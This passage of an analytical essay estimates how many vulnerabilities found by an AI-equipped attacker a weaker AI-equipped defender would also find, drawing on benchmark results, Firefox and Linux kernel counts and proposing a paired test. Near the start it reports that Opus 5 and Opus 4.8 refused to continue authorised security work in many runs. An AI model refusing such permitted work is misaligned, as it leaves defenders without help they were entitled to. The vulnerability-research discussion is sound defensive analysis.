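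That is probably a little generous to weak defenders. Each run could submit only one exploit, so an agent that found an easy flaw could not also report a harder one. Three flaws account for 57 of the 124 successful runs. The results also reflect refusals as well as skill. Opus 5 refused to continue in 42 percent of its runs and Opus 4.8 in 25 percent, even though Anthropic had cleared both for security work. Zhang and colleagues saw no refusals in the transcripts they had from the other agents. A defender whose model refuses will find fewer flaws than the model could, and an attacker may be using a model that doesn't refuse.

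Which model is stronger can also depend on the kind of flaw. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) reports an August test on 144 confirmed access-control mistakes, which let one user reach another user's data. Mythos found 20, or 13.9 percent. Claude Opus 5 found about 55, or 38.2 percent, and 14 of the 17 set-ups found more than Mythos. If an attacker used Opus 5 to look for flaws of this kind, a defender using Mythos could find at most 20 of the attacker's 55, or 36 percent. Semgrep didn't publish which flaws each model found, so the real overlap could be much lower.

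The comparison isn't quite fair to Mythos, because Semgrep could run it only inside an Anthropic product that looks for many kinds of flaw, and used a different method to match its findings with the list. The results for GPT-5.6-Sol matter more for overlap. Semgrep ran that model inside three search systems, one of them Semgrep's own product, and the share of flaws found varied by a factor of 6.5. If an attacker used the best of those systems and a defender used the worst, the defender could find at most 15 percent of the flaws the attacker found, even though both used the same model.

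## Producing an overlap estimate for a weaker defender and a stronger attacker

The direct comparisons between models cover 13 Android apps, one browser and a few famous bugs. Estimating overlap for other software means extrapolating from those comparisons or from the much longer record on human researchers.

An overlap estimate has to start with a precise question, because "about 30 percent of bugs overlap" could refer to any of the published rates. A usable question would be, "Of the high-severity flaws that an attacker finds in version 7 of this program in three months, using model X and $1 million, what share will the defender have found by the same date, using model Y and $100,000?" The question should also specify the search system around each model, which Semgrep's results showed to matter.

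### Starting from a human rate

The next step is to pick the human rate whose definition comes closest to the question.

| Question | Closest human rate |
|---|---|
| How much of a secret stockpile will outsiders publish in a year? | 11 to 14 percent, from Ablon and Bogart's survival data |
| Will anyone else report a serious browser flaw during a three-month embargo? | 9.5 percent, from Chrome's duplicates |
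| How much of one reporter's list do all other reporters also have before the fix? | 21 percent for Chrome, 39 percent for Android |

The defender in every row is a crowd, but the question above is about one defender. The observation windows also differ, so the analyst has to correct for both.

The Chrome figure is too low because of early patching. If the first month's rate of 6.9 percent had continued, 19 percent of the flaws would have had a second report after three months (1 − 0.931³). Since easy flaws tend to be found again early, the corrected figure is probably between 9.5 and 19 percent.

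If ten equally active parties produced those second reports, the chance that one particular party reports a given flaw is 1 − 0.905^(1/10), or 1 percent, at the low end and about 2 percent at the high end. Ten is an arbitrary number, because nobody has published how many people were seriously searching Chrome. Doubling the number of parties roughly halves the estimates.

A careful reading of the human data gives coverage of 1 or 2 percent for a single human rival, not the 10 or 20 percent that a careless reading gives. Neither figure is a good estimate for AI. The lower one mostly reflects how little of a huge program one person can get through in three months, and an AI defender doesn't have that limit.

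### Why AI should raise overlap

Suppose an attacker and a defender each read a random 5 percent of a program's code and find every flaw in it. The defender will find only about 5 percent of the flaws the attacker finds, because they rarely read the same lines. Sparse sampling like this favours the attacker.

If the defender reads all the code, coverage depends only on what share of the flaws the attacker finds it can recognise. A defender that recognises 80 percent of them leaves the attacker with the other 20 percent. Defenders who search this thoroughly before each release would also stop most new flaws from shipping.

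Fuzzers seemed to offer the same thing, but someone has to set one up for each program, and fuzzers have barely touched much important code. A language model can start on any source file. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, an essay on Carlini's method of asking a model about each file in turn, explains that this simple loop works because a model answers differently each time and a new starting file sends it along a different path through the code. Detection rates have also risen quickly. *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, by Aggarwal and Singh, describes a US government contest in which AI systems searched for flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source projects. The best systems found 37 percent of them in the 2024 semifinal and 86 percent in the 2025 final, though planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

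Shared tools, which Torvalds blamed for the kernel's duplicate reports, push in the same direction, and so does shared training.

An optimistic guess is that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools such as fuzzers, found 70 to 80 percent of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. If that is right, at most three severe flaws remain for every seven found, and no later model can find as many in the same code. The guess assumes that most severe flaws are easy to recognise for anyone who reads the right lines, and that Mythos found thousands largely because nobody had looked before. Exceptions to the first assumption include flaws that depend on precise timing or on a program reusing memory it has already released, and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols.

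Some defenders are even more optimistic. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, as saying that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". In Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*, he says Mozilla hasn't seen a bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. That is some evidence against the existence of flaws that humans can't find, although it doesn't cover flaws that Mythos also misses. Prossimo, a project that promotes memory-safe software, suggests that language models might remove as much as 95 percent of the existing vulnerabilities in some software, but warns that any later change to the code, including a fix, can introduce new ones.

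### What stronger models have found since

AISLE shares the opposing view that each stronger model exposes a new layer of flaws, so a defender one step behind always misses the newest. Responding directly to Holley, the security company Root Evidence argues that some vulnerabilities will remain however good the tools become, and that finding them will take human expertise. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) predicts that as models improve, the remaining flaws will become more complex and the advantage will pass back and forth between attackers and defenders.

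Firefox is a test case because a newer model searched it after Mythos did. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity. Mythos had found 271 flaws, of which 180 were high severity.

A shrinking catch can be used to estimate how much is left. Suppose two equally good searches follow each other, with the vendor fixing everything the first one finds. If each finds a share *p* of the flaws present, the second finds 1 − *p* times as many as the first. Aggarwal and Singh give the resulting formula, which comes from Geer, as

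total = *n*₁² / (*n*₁ − *n*₂),

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the two catches. For Firefox this is 180²/(180 − 81), or 327 high-severity flaws, of which Mythos found 55 percent. GPT-6 Cyber was probably the better searcher, which would make the true total smaller. If it found every flaw that remained, the total is 261 and Mythos found 69 percent.

The guess of 70 to 80 percent therefore looks only a little high for Firefox. Counting the severe flaws that earlier tools found that spring would raise the share by a few points, and some of the 81 may be in code written after April, which Mythos never examined. Counting severe flaws that GPT-6 Cyber missed would lower the share.

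The same counts put a ceiling of 69 percent on coverage. A defender with Mythos would have covered that share of an attacker's list if the attacker had run GPT-6 Cyber on the April code and found all 180 of Mythos's flaws plus the 81. If the attacker had found only half of the 180, coverage would have been 90/171, or 53 percent. Both figures are far above the 7.5 percent ceiling for Anthropic's earlier two-week search with Opus 4.6, which is consistent with the idea that dense searching raises overlap.

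Linux looks worse for defenders. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single run in which the company's cyber model confirmed 948 flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a Linux machine, and wrote patches for them. By then, kernel developers had been receiving AI-generated reports every day for most of a year. According to Bot Mutiny, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 flaws in the same research set-up. If all 166 are among the 948, the weaker model exploited 17.5 percent of the flaws the stronger one confirmed. A defender would probably do better, since it only has to find a flaw, not exploit it.

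Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, reports that people were already publicly discussing a third of the flaws the model found. If the attacker is a strong model and the defender is the whole public, this is a rough measure of how many of the attacker's flaws the defender already knows about. It leaves out privately reported flaws, and a flaw under discussion may still lack a patch.

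Firefox and Linux may differ because Mozilla had searched its code systematically with a strong model, while many of the kernel's reports came from scattered individuals. An analyst should therefore find out how thoroughly strong models have already searched the program. If the search was thorough, a weaker defender may find few new flaws, but the flaws an attacker could easily have found will also be gone.

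### Code that defenders don't search

The case for dense sampling applies only where defenders search. An attacker can look elsewhere, and sometimes knows which code defenders haven't searched. For example, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects publishes reports on which code its fuzzers reach.

If *w* is the share of the attacker's finds that lie in code the defender searched, and *c* is the defender's coverage within that code, then

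coverage = *w* × *c*.

If a defender has 60 percent coverage in the code it searches, and the attacker searches only that code, the defender's overall coverage is also 60 percent. If the attacker gets two-thirds of its finds from other code, overall coverage falls to 20 percent, even if neither side's skill changes. The attacker largely determines *w*, and can choose where to search after seeing where defenders are working.

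Shostack + Associates' *Vulnerability Finding* observes that most software hasn't had the attention that premier projects get. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, by Schneier and David Lie, argues that models do best on software like the code they trained on, such as popular open-source projects. Models are weaker on industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banking software, where few defenders with strong models are looking. An attacker with expertise in one of those fields could get much more out of the same model. One commenter on the essay doubted that anybody needs a Mythos-level model there, because such software is typically so insecure. If the commenter is right, cheap models could help defenders a good deal in these fields, provided somebody runs them.

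Attackers can choose which software to search for flaws, but only from what their targets use. Someone who wants to get into any hospital can pick the least secure device on the market, but someone who wants to get into one person's fully updated phone has far less choice.

Attackers' and defenders' budgets can differ as much as their skill. Kovacs (2026) calculates in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* that OpenAI's Linux run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per flaw. At that average price, a volunteer project with $100,000 would find 78 of the 948 flaws, or 8 percent. It would probably do better, because easy flaws cost less than average to find. Defenders can also get help that attackers can't. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Mozilla free use of their models, and Anthropic's programme for giving defenders access to Mythos included up to $100 million in credits, according to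 Epoch AI.

### Putting the adjustments together

When the defender's model is one step behind the attacker's, the evidence for *c*, the defender's coverage of the code that both sides search, is thin but usable. GPT-5.5 found between 57 and 93 percent of the flaws that GPT-5.6-Sol found in Android apps. It also found three of six Mythos-linked flaws when researchers gave it the right files. The Firefox counts imply an upper limit of 69 percent for Mythos. A range of 50 to 70 percent for *c* seems reasonable when both sides search hard.

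Suppose that 60 to 90 percent of the vulnerabilities the attacker finds are in code the defender also searches, and that the defender's smaller budget makes it miss between zero and half of the matches it would otherwise find. Multiplying the middle values gives 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 34 percent. Using all the low values gives 15 percent, and using all the high values gives 63 percent.

This range is wide, and two of its three inputs are judgments about a particular attacker and defender, but it still excludes some estimates. The human estimate of 1 or 2 percent for a single rival is too low unless the defender barely searches or the attacker searches almost entirely different code. Ninety percent is too high unless the attacker searches only code that the defender has searched with an equally good model. For a bigger capability gap, such as the one between Opus 4.6 and Mythos, the Firefox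 ceilings of 7.5 to 34 percent are a better starting point for *c*, and the overlap could easily be below 10 percent.

### Measuring coverage instead

A paired test would replace most of this guesswork. Researchers would give both models the same program without telling them where the flaws are, then count how many of the flaws found by the stronger model the weaker model also found. Epoch AI noted in June that public benchmarks for finding flaws in source code had no room left to show improvement. It thought the nearest alternative was a private Anthropic test that also scores exploitation.

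The testers should freeze one version of the code, preferably a recent one, because a model whose training data included the fix for a flaw finds that flaw partly from memory. David and Gervais cut off internet access and kept patch identifiers, advisories and the answers out of their prompts. Their design would suit a larger test, except that it gave each model the file containing the flaw.

Each model should run with a recorded budget of money, computing and time. Equal budgets isolate the difference in skill. A second run with realistic budgets is closer to what defenders want to know. The stronger model should also search twice, for comparison.

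Someone then has to confirm the finds, because false positives on the attacker's list make coverage look too low. *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (Axios, 2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, saw a false-positive rate of about 30 percent with several strong models, though the rate fell as the company taught the models about its environment. If 18 of an attacker's 60 reported flaws were false and the defender had matched 24 of the real ones, coverage would be 24/42, or 57 percent, rather than 24/60, or 40 percent.

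The usual way to confirm a find is to have the model write and run a test that triggers the flaw. Mozilla says its early experiments, in which models only read the code, produced too many false positives for it to expand them. Its later system creates reproducible test cases and discards claims it can't reproduce. This method works well for memory errors, but a mistake in access control may need a human reviewer.

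Testers should match the defender's and attacker's flaws by root cause, which they can check by applying the fix for the defender's flaw and rerunning the attacker's test. Matching by public CVE number would be a mistake because vendors don't have to assign CVEs to flaws they find themselves, and how they group flaws can change. Mozilla used to group internally found memory errors under one CVE and now publishes a separate advisory for each bug (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*). David and Gervais graded their results by hand because keyword matching couldn't reliably distinguish the right flaw from another real one in the same file.

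Suppose the attacker has 60 confirmed finds and the defender also found 24 of them. Coverage is 40 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 29 to 53 percent. Reducing the margin to five points either way would take roughly 370 attacker finds. The interval is too narrow if many of the flaws come from a few files, because a defender that can analyze one of those files well will probably find several flaws in it.

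Results should be reported separately for each severity level. If 12 of the 60 finds are critical and the defender has 3 of those, it covers 25 percent of them, with an interval of about 9 to 53 percent. Most tests will have too few severe flaws for a precise estimate, which is a reason to pool results from several programs.

A test on one program leaves out the attacker's choice of target. To include it, the testers could assemble a large collection of software, let the defender commit to a search plan, and then let the attacker's team see the plan and search wherever it likes. Comparing the result with the single-program result would give a direct estimate of *w*, currently the weakest number in the calculation.

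### What coverage buys

High coverage protects less than it seems to, because an attacker may need only one flaw. If an attacker has found 20 flaws and the defender has a 90 percent chance of covering each, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are covered is 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent. On average, two are left uncovered. For an even chance of covering all 20, the defender would need about a 97 percent chance of covering each.

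This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes the defender finds each vulnerability independently. The defender may instead catch every vulnerability in the parts of the program it understands and miss all of them in the other parts. In the extreme case where it finds either all 20 or none, the chance of complete coverage is 90 percent.

Coverage helps more against attacks that chain several flaws. If an exploit needs three flaws and the defender's chances of finding each are independent, the chance that the defender misses all three is 22 percent at 40 percent coverage (0.6³) and 0.1 percent at 90 percent. A determined attacker can build other chains from its spare flaws, but each takes time and money, so even partial coverage makes attacks more expensive. Holley says that Mozilla used to regard eliminating exploits as unrealistic, and aimed to make them so expensive that only attackers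 with practically unlimited budgets could afford them.

Matching a flaw protects users only once they have installed the patch. Suppose the vendor has patched 18 of the 24 matched flaws by the day of the attack. Then 42 of the attacker's 60 flaws still work against an updated machine, so effective coverage is 30 percent. All 60 work against a machine that hasn't been updated. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it said that over 99 percent of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched. Even if those vulnerabilities had made up 90 percent of an attacker's stock, patches would have removed less than 1 percent of the stock by then.

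Patching takes people away from other work. In *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*, 何 (2026) reports that Firefox's developers now spend 27 percent of their engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10 percent a year earlier. Ajit Varma, the head of Firefox, is fairly optimistic that AI is moving just fast enough for the team to fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Smaller projects don't have a comparable number of developers to reassign to security fixes.

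Attackers can also use patches to find flaws they had missed. Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reports signs that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, can use a Firefox patch to work out how to attack older versions. Suppose the defender in the test had found 50 flaws, including 24 of the attacker's 60. Once the vendor ships all 50 fixes, the attacker can learn about the 26 it had missed. An updated machine then faces the attacker's other 36 flaws, while a machine that hasn't updated could face 86.
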